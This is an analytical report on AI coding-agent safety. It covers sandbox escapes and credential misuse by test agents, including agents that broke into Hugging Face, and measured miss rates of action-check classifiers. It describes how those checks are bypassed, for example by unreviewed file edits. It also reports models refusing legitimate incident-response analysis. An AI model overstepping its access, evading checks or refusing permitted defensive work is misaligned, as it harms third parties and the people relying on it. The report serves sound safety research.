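The example understates how severe the leak could be, because the agent in it can reach nothing more valuable than the firm's own database. OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems. Such an accident could cost a small firm far more than losing everything it keeps in production.

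### Whether a leak is itself a permission failure

Defenders of the permissions view can reply that an agent using an exposed credential already had access to it, and one leaving a flawed sandbox already had a route out. In both cases, the deployer gave the agent more access than intended. On this view, the accidents confirm that permissions determine the worst case and show only that deployers measure permissions badly.

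Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in the AISI incident, since AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the filters. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

The reply is a good one only if the deployer could have discovered the excess access in advance.

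| What failed | Example | Could the deployer have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten credential in the agent's surroundings | PocketOS | Yes, by searching the files the agent could read |
| A network connection left open by mistake | Anthropic's and Google's tests | Yes, by trying to connect from inside the sandbox |
| Broad access that the deployer gave on purpose | AISI's test | The access, yes, but not everything an agent might do with it |
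| An unknown flaw in the sandbox | OpenAI's test in July | Not the flaw itself, but earlier breaches had given warning |
| Another party's exposed credential or missing check | Hugging Face users' credentials, the gym's booking system | Usually not |

PocketOS and the misconfigured tests fit the permissions view well. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This validation requires no understanding of the model, but it can be unclear who is responsible for it. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

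The AISI case fits less well than Willison's reaction implies. AISI could have predicted that an agent with open internet access could attack somebody, but it could not have calculated how bad the worst attack would be, because that depended on which strangers' systems had weaknesses and whether a software project's maintainer was paying attention.

OpenAI's case is the hardest for the permissions view to explain. Nobody knew about the flaw that the agents used in July, so no review of permissions could have listed it. The agents then used Hugging Face users' credentials, which OpenAI had not issued and could not revoke. If the flaw and the credentials count as part of the agents' permissions, so do every undiscovered flaw in the deployer's software and every password left online. The claim that permissions determine severity is then true by definition, and it doesn't help anyone decide what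 an agent may safely do.

Stricter permissions could still have helped. By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had repeatedly got out through Artifactory, and it could have run the tests without any such service. After the incident, it removed Artifactory from that environment and initially denied all outbound network access. A deployer can choose a limit that strict in advance without knowing about any particular flaw. Such a limit would have prevented the attack unless the agents had found another way out, but agents that cannot install software or look anything up are less useful for most jobs.

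The permissions view should therefore be narrowed to say that permissions determine the worst case if the limits hold against the model in question. This condition is easiest to meet when the dangerous resource is absent or disconnected. An agent cannot use a production key that the firm has destroyed, or reach a database on a machine with no network connection. The condition is harder to meet when only software keeps the agent away from the resource, and it becomes harder as models improve at finding flaws. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that no single control is fully robust. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

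These incidents don't show that hosting determines the worst case. A forgotten key, an open connection or an unknown flaw is just as dangerous to a firm that pays a provider as to one that runs its own model. The incidents do give some support to the view that provider hosting matters, because they show that deployers' limits do fail, and a second check by the provider is useful when that happens.

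A deployer can allow for this by working out the worst-case loss twice, first with the permissions it meant to give and then assuming the agent has found the most powerful credential it could reach. For the firm in the example, the losses are $5,000 and $500,000. If the firm could not survive the larger loss, it needs a backup that the credential cannot delete.

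## How often provider checks stop harmful actions

A provider's check can make up for a failed permission limit only if it catches most of the harmful calls that get past the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured the action checks in their own coding agents, and outside researchers have tested the same products. The miss rates they found range from under 10% to over 90%, largely because the tests counted different things as harmful.

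### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, such as a ban on a particular command. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project's folder without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

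Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says project files are exempt because reviewing every edit would slow down routine coding, and developers can inspect edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies. This reasoning is weaker if the project folder holds files that control a running system, because an edit to those files can take effect before anyone looks at it.

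The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of the agent's tools, which could contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped when Anthropic included both. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

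Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it can't determine whether an agent that cancels a job the user never named found the job's number in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, only if the first pass flags the action. By default, the classifier treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

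When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the action still doesn't run, but the agent carries on with its task. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier fails to return a decision.

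### The first tests

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch two kinds of accident. In one, an overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. In the other, the agent makes an honest mistake about what it is acting on, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy.

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

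The 17% miss rate partly reflects a choice about how often to interrupt people. The quick pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. False alarms matter because harmful calls are rare. Suppose each of the 10,000 yearly tasks in the worked example involves 20 tool calls, and two of those 200,000 calls are destructive. With its 0.4% false-alarm rate, auto mode would block about 800 harmless calls a year, while the quick pass alone would block about 17,000. Agents can usually recover from a false alarm by finding another way to do the task, but a user who sees hundreds of them may stop taking blocks seriously.

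The 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. It still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

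Attacks seem easier to catch than accidents. In the same tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Later, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. Anthropic says the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is a poor estimate of the share of accidents the classifier misses.

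### People and the classifier on the same commands

A provider check's miss rate is easier to judge when compared with that of the person it replaces. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

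Testers also became less careful as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were not working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. A developer guarding a real customer database might pay more attention, so the study probably understates how well people do when they have something to lose. The classifier's 11% miss rate is harder to excuse, because the commands were clearly dangerous and real stakes would not change how the classifier performs.

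The study also suggests that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (about 15%). Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The failures of credentials and sandboxes may overlap less with the classifier's.

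### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company would score 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

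Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is the most direct evidence that a provider's check makes severe accidents rarer, because it measures harm in actual use and separates serious harm from trivial harm. However, it compares auto mode with a person clicking through prompts, not with an agent that has no check.

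The flagging could produce the gap by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 100,000 sessions and that 63 in each contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm is equally common in both modes. This could happen if blocked attempts make the pipeline more likely to flag a session, because more auto mode sessions would then be flagged where no harm resulted. Anthropic reports the shares but not how many sessions each mode had or how many the pipeline flagged.

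Auto mode was also still optional in those months. Careful users may have kept manual approval for production work, where mistakes do more damage, as Anthropic recommends. That would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to do harm in each session.

The 2.4% may also be too low because a model did the grading. If the grader interprets users' messages the way the classifier does, it may share the classifier's tendency to infer consent that users didn't give. It would then count some harmful actions in auto mode as requested and leave them out of the figure.

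Anthropic had an interest in a favourable comparison, as it did with its figures on permission prompts. Its August announcement also reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models succeeded with auto mode on. Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation of that result. The session comparison needs independent confirmation more, because Anthropic chose and graded the sessions itself, while an outside company ran the hijacking test.

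### A test with ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 routine infrastructure requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named their targets, how many items matched and how much was at stake. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change.

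They ran the requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with auto mode, inside isolated containers. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these affected an off-limits item. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

A small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. The test environments kept operational records, such as a list of stored files, inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the list directly, and auto mode does not review such edits. In one example from Ji and colleagues, auto mode blocks a command to cancel somebody else's job but allows an edit that deletes the same job from the list. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate is still 70% without them.

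Most of the difference between the two results comes from the kind of mistake each test measured. Anthropic collected actions that someone had considered dangerous, such as force-pushes and large deletions. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden items next to each other, so a harmful command could differ from a correct one only in the name of its target. They describe their test as a stress test and say its result does not contradict Anthropic's. But this kind of mistake, acting on the wrong target, was the most common cause in the 72 cases of real harm that Wang and colleagues collected.

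### Rules that nobody wrote down

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Each agent had its own checker and proposed its own actions. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%), and OpenAI Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. None was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

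Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but a checker could not learn that from the request.

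The high miss rates are partly unfair as a measure of the checkers, because the text they were given left out a rule they needed. A human reviewer with the same text could not have applied the rule either, although a careful one might have asked for clarification. But accidents often happen because the user didn't think to state a limit. If neither the deployer's permissions nor the request includes that limit, the permissions and the provider's check will both fail to stop the same call.

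The checks erred much less often when Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user and to a particular component. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. The checks also blocked fewer permitted actions by mistake, with the share falling from 42% to 2% for Claude Code.

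The sentence stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, whereas a busy user would probably leave something out.

Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 harmful actions instead of 10, but only because the model refused all 197 requests for a second, slower check. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

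Giving checkers more information helped only when the rules were clear. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through the same checking procedure, with and without the results of the agent's tools. When the tool results were added, the average miss rate rose from 58% to 62% with the original requests, but fell from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated. For example, a checker that learns a file belongs to a colleague can use that fact only if it also knows colleagues' files are off limits.

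### Misses on minor and serious actions

For the worst accidents, the relevant miss rate is the one for serious actions, which could be lower than the average. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the scope stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as weakly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it predicted that the effect would be small or reversible.

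A checker like this can miss many minor oversteps and still stop most disasters if it rates the risk correctly. It would fail on an important database that looks unimportant. In the same run with the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 actions as authorised, so its assessment of risk did not stop them.

Ji and colleagues found that the stakes had a smaller effect. Auto mode missed 88% of harmful actions in low-impact environments, such as a development queue, and 75% in high-impact ones, such as production. But it also blocked 35% of permitted actions in high-impact environments, compared with 9% in low-impact ones.

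### OpenAI's automatic review

Codex relies on its sandbox for most actions and reviews only those that need to leave it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning on auto-review gives the agent no new permissions. It only has another agent, instead of a person, answer the agent's requests to leave the sandbox. The sandbox therefore firmly limits only the actions that stay inside it. The damage an approved action can do depends on the credentials and systems available outside.

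*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Real work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to measure a miss rate, so the company used synthetic ones. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It stopped 99.3% of hijacking cases that involved running an attacker's code or sending data out, but 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. The reviewer missed about 10% of overeager actions, whereas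 Yang and colleagues measured a 93% miss rate for Codex. Anthropic's own figure differs from Ji and colleagues' in a similar way, probably for the same reason.

The more than 100-fold drop that EHO Musings quoted comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The test measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. That rate could likewise be more than 100 times lower with the scaffold and system prompt that customers get in Codex than with the simple prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

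OpenAI served the model in both conditions and changed only the scaffolding, meaning the software and instructions around the model. The result therefore cannot show what an agent loses when no provider serves the model. OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" drop this far, so the typical reduction may be smaller.

OpenAI also ran its automatic review on recorded runs from the incident. The review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is better evidence for the value of an action check, since the break-in took many steps and a block at an early one might have ended it. But a replay can't show what the agents would have done after a block. They were unusually persistent and might have looked for a route that the review would not have flagged. OpenAI also knew by then how the attack had worked, which could have influenced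 which runs it tested.

### The worked example with measured miss rates

In the worked example, a firm's agent has production access and makes two destructive calls a year, each costing $500,000. If a check misses 17% of them, 0.34 get through per year on average. The expected yearly loss falls from $1,000,000 to $170,000 and the chance of at least one loss in a year falls from 86% to 29%, but the worst single loss is still $500,000.

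The result depends heavily on which test best resembles the firm's accidents. All the rates for automatic checks in this table are for Claude Code.

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Expected yearly loss | Chance of a loss in a year | Worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | $1,000,000 | 86% | $500,000 |
| Paid testers approving by hand | 86% | $864,000 | 82% | $500,000 |
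| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 81% | $810,000 | 80% | $500,000 |
| Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 54% | $540,000 | 66% | $500,000 |
| Overeager actions, Anthropic | 17% | $170,000 | 29% | $500,000 |
| Clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic | 11% | $110,000 | 20% | $500,000 |
| Requests with the scope stated, Yang and colleagues | 8% | $80,000 | 15% | $500,000 |

A deployer whose agents tend to run obviously drastic commands can expect results near the lower rows. One whose agents pick the wrong item from a list of similar ones should expect less protection. Even in the best row, the expected loss is eight times the $10,000 that the firm could get it down to by giving the agent only a test credential.

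The calculation also assumes that a blocked agent does not try again. Suppose it tries the same deletion in up to three different ways before auto mode hands control back to the user. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 43%, and the expected yearly loss is about $430,000. The attempts are probably not fully independent, because a classifier that blocks a deletion once is likely to block it again. But its decisions vary. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

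### Checks before and after an action runs

An action check runs before the action's effects are known, and it must be quick because the agent is waiting for it. A monitor that runs afterwards has more time and can use the results.

If one call does all the damage, as at PocketOS, only a check before execution can reduce it. Auto mode's current default rules cover such a deletion because they require the classifier to block the removal of a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The classifier might still have failed to apply the rule correctly.

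Anthropic describes a case of its own in which a check caught harmful commands in time. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a monitor reading the log an hour later would have been too late to save the jobs.

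Monitoring after a session ends can still limit damage that builds up over days, as in the July break-in. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor reviewed its internal agents' sessions after they ended and passed suspicious cases to people. Suppose an agent runs a one-hour session every hour, and a mistake in its setup exposes 1,000 customer records each time. Over three days, it would expose 72,000 records. If a reviewer finds the mistake and stops the agent one hour after the first session ends, only two sessions run and 2,000 records are exposed.

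In the worked example, a monitor that detects harmful calls only after they run doesn't reduce the firm's losses by itself, because each loss comes from a single call. If the firm also delays deletions for a week, the monitor has time to detect them, and the firm pays $20,000 to restore the data after each detected deletion instead of losing $500,000. If the monitor detects every deletion in time, the expected yearly loss is $40,000, less than a quarter of the expected loss with the 17% check and no delay. Using the delay, the monitor and the check together reduces the expected yearly loss to $6,800, and the worst single loss is $20,000 as long as the monitor never fails.

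## Whether the protection depends on who serves the model

An action check needs a model that judges the proposed call and a scaffold that waits for the verdict. The company that serves the agent's model doesn't have to supply either. In Claude Code, the classifier is a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic now lets deployers choose a different one. Claude Code can call the classifier itself or have the server review actions while handling the agent's ordinary requests. If the server doesn't offer that review, perhaps because software in between strips out the request, Claude Code goes back to calling the classifier itself. A similar check could protect an agent that has no provider, if somebody installs it.

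### Which checks each arrangement includes

The table shows what deployers get under six arrangements as of December 2026. The first four rows use Anthropic's and OpenAI's services as examples.

| Arrangement | On by default | Optional | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app (Claude Code) | Action check in interactive sessions; scan of tool results for hidden instructions | Approval by hand, sandbox, the deployer's own rules | Review of most edits inside the project folder |
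| Developer's API with the deployer's own scaffold | Screening of requests; at OpenAI, also abuse-monitoring logs | An action check that the deployer builds or installs | The action check from the developer's app |
| Cloud reseller (Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock) | Action check with newer models, approval by hand with older ones | Sandbox, the deployer's own rules | Company-wide settings delivered through Anthropic's servers |
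| Zero-retention contract | Checks on each request | Automatic review across requests, with the data in the customer's storage | Routine review of stored conversations by the provider |
| Outside host of open weights | Whatever the host has chosen to run | Guard model, action check, sandbox | Monitoring by the model's developer |
| Self-hosting | Only the scaffold's own defaults | Guard model, action check, sandbox | Monitoring by any provider |

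In August 2026 Anthropic left the action check off by default for API customers and cloud resellers so that administrators could review the change first. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with it on every plan and through every provider, unless the model doesn't support it. According to Anthropic's *Availability by model provider*, auto mode on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry supports only certain models, such as Opus 4.7 or later. A session with an older model starts with manual approval, so two customers of the same cloud company can have very different protection.

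Claude Code starts unattended scripts in manual mode. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, it denies any call that needs approval unless the deployer has allowed it beforehand. This default is stricter than the classifier because it doesn't depend on judging the call correctly. But a developer whose overnight script keeps stalling has an obvious reason to allow too much.

The second row matters most for the dispute. A firm that writes its own scaffold and calls the developer's API gets the same model from the same company as a Claude Code user, but without Claude Code's action check. If its agent sends a mistaken deletion to a database, the provider may notice something in the conversation, but the firm's own software controls whether the deletion is delayed. This firm may be no better protected against accidents that a single call causes than a self-hosting deployer, and it may be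 less protected than a self-hosting deployer whose scaffold has an action check.

It is hard to generalize about third-party hosts of open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't make every host run the same checks. A deployer who switches hosts for a lower price should find out what the new host screens, since it may differ from the old one even when the model is the same.

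### Records that a provider keeps

A check before execution examines the pending call, but an investigation afterwards needs records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts and responses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep the content of API conversations by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days of retention.

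Customers with sensitive data can ask for a zero-retention contract. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. OpenAI warns that some risks appear only across several interactions, such as an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop. A check on one request can still cover much of a session, because the scaffold normally sends the conversation so far. It is weaker when harm builds up over many sessions. Suppose an agent starts a new session every hour and each time cancels ten subscriptions that it misidentifies as expired. Each session looks like routine cleanup, but 240 cancellations in a day should prompt a review.

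Both companies now offer a way around this problem. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, an automatic system looks for patterns in data that the customer stores and reports only the type and severity of what it finds to OpenAI. Anthropic offers eligible organisations a comparable arrangement for its Fable and Mythos models. Otherwise it requires data retention, which it considers essential to "detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected customers to dislike the requirement.

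That argument is about attacks, and retaining data probably helps less with accidents. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where one request did all the damage. It could help a provider discover that one of its models makes the same mistake at many firms, but the developer may not hold the records. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data that Anthropic requires to be retained stays in the cloud company's environment.

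### Guards for a self-hosted agent

A self-hosting deployer can install three kinds of protection beyond narrow permissions. The simplest is a set of fixed rules in the scaffold, such as a ban on DROP TABLE or a requirement that a person approve every deletion. These rules don't depend on the model server. Claude Code's sandbox and hooks (small programs that can run before or after a tool call) work with every provider for the same reason.

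Guard models, which classify text, are a second option. Anyone can run Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard beside an agent, because both are open-weight. Their developers built them mainly to recognise harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. A command that deletes the wrong customer's files contains no such content. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the deployer writes, which could cover tool calls, but good results on harmful content would be little evidence that it can judge tool calls.

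Some measurements exist for the third option, an action check built into an open-source scaffold. Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents, including Qwen Code, an open-source agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen Code's checker missed a larger share of out-of-scope actions than Claude Code's, but no larger a share than Codex's. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the results don't rank the three precisely, but they suggest that an open-source check can perform about as well as one from a major provider. When requests stated their scope, Qwen Code's checker missed 20% of out-of-scope actions. In the worked example, that miss rate would leave an expected yearly loss of $200,000, compared with $1,000,000 without any check.

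A firm that runs its own guard can also give it information that an outside provider seldom has, such as a list of every production database and who owns which files. Yang and colleagues found that checkers made the fewest mistakes when they had both a clear scope and the results of the agent's tools. Providers can accept such information too. In Claude Code, a deployer's hook can attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read, for example that the agent has just connected to the live database. A self-hosting firm can give its guard this information without sending details of its systems to another company.

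How many self-hosting deployers use any of this is much harder to establish than what they could install. Claude Code sessions pass through Anthropic's own product, so the company could report that a quarter of them started with permission prompts off. No company can observe the use of downloaded models in this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that their use is much less centralised, which makes their spread and effects difficult to track. An internet scan for exposed model servers could count some of them, but it wouldn't show whether a scaffold running elsewhere checks the resulting tool calls.

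### How much a second check adds

Two checks protect a deployer well only if they miss different calls. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers provides data on one pair, a person and the auto mode classifier. Auto mode stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers missed, the testers stopped 6 that auto mode missed, both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110 (10.4%).

If the two had made unrelated errors, the share that both missed would have been the product of their miss rates:

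(910 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053) = 86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%,

or about 100 commands. Multiplying the miss rates therefore makes the pair look slightly safer than it was. By an ordinary statistical test, unrelated errors would produce a gap this large in only about one study in 200. However, that test treats every command as a separate trial, and many testers may have seen the same commands.

If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6. That gap of ten is small relative to all 1,053 commands but large relative to what the testers could have added. The testers and the classifier may both have missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

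The same arithmetic gives a range of expected losses for two automatic checks. Suppose a firm adds its own guard, which misses 20% of destructive calls, to a provider's check that misses 17%. If their errors are unrelated, 3.4% of destructive calls get past both, and the expected yearly loss in the worked example is $34,000. If the guard misses everything that the provider's check misses, the loss stays at $170,000. The testers and the classifier were about 60% of the way from unrelated errors to complete overlap. With a similar overlap here, the loss would be roughly $118,000, and a firm that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate it by more than two-thirds.

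Deployers who self-host can choose a guard from a different developer than the agent's model, which may reduce the overlap. Claude Code normally has one Claude model review another, and if the default classifier is unavailable, it may use the same model that proposed the action. A model that has misread a request may well misread it again as a reviewer. But using a different developer's model does not guarantee different mistakes. The testers were not language models, yet they missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, more than would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

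### Who sets up the check

A self-hosting deployer has to set up both the permissions and the guard. An administrator who thinks the agent can't reach the production key has little reason to install a guard for production. In Salomon and colleagues' field example, the same developers had left production credentials in their environments and turned off approval prompts.

This can matter more than the quality of the guard. Suppose the 1,000 firms that each try to confine their agent to a test copy all self-host. Fifty have left a production key within reach, which leads to 100 production accidents a year without a check. Now suppose 800 of the firms install a guard that misses one destructive call in ten.

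| Who runs a check among the 50 careless firms | Production accidents per year |
|---|---|
| 40 firms, the same share as among all firms | 28 |
| 10 firms, because careless firms rarely install one | 82 |
| All 50, because the check is on by default | 10 |

The guard is equally good in all three rows, and the first two rows have the same number of users overall. The results differ depending on whether the firms that need the guard have it. These figures are invented, but they show why a default set by somebody else is valuable. An outside provider's check is already on for every firm, so the provider doesn't need to know that a firm has been careless.

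The advantage shrinks if people turn the default off. If a quarter of the 50 firms did so, they would have about 33 accidents a year, slightly more than in the first row. The developers of an open-source scaffold can also set a default by turning on an action check for everyone who installs it, including people who run the model themselves. These developers can't suspend accounts and may never learn how often the check fails, but neither ability would help prevent a single destructive call.

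A deployer's mistakes can also weaken a provider's check. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, but a narrow one still lets matching commands run without review. If a developer has approved a particular cleanup script and the script later points at production, the classifier may never check the call. Administrators can also list storage locations as trusted, which lets the agent send data there in auto mode. If a listed folder is actually open to the public, the permissions and the check will both allow the leak. The list covers only data transfers, so it doesn't authorize the agent to delete what is stored there.

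### When the provider is also the deployer

A provider's judgment is separate from the deployer's only if they are different organisations. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was the developer, provider and deployer. It designed the sandbox and switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and no outside company was in a position to question either decision.

OpenAI's internal teams didn't provide the missing independence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had noticed the agents' message board and internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how important this was. The company later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

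OpenAI discovered its role almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The victim therefore provided the independent check, since Hugging Face neither served the models nor set their permissions.

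The agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Axios doesn't report that they tampered with the tool, but credentials like these could help an agent do so. A self-hosted guard has a similar weakness if it runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent, because a mistaken command could stop it or change its rules. Running the guard on a separate machine that the agent's credentials can't reach would remove most of this risk, and an outside provider already has that separation.

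The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary customers. A car rental software company that uses an OpenAI model makes its own mistakes with credentials, and OpenAI has no reason to make the same ones. But a provider can misjudge an alert or fail to pass it on in their case too, and customers can't easily find out how often this happens.

Outside assessors have started to examine this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The trial found several previously unknown weaknesses. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI in the summer had only six days. They couldn't query the main model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were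 often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Their proposal focuses on how AI companies use agents internally, so the assessments would reveal less about the action checks that customers rely on.

### When a provider's rules slow the recovery

A provider's safeguards can also make an accident worse by hindering people who are trying to limit the damage. After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. It first tried models behind commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) states that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI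 gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It used the model to reconstruct the order of events and identify which credentials the intruders had touched. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to anyone outside the company. Speed matters because a credential that nobody has identified as stolen may still work.

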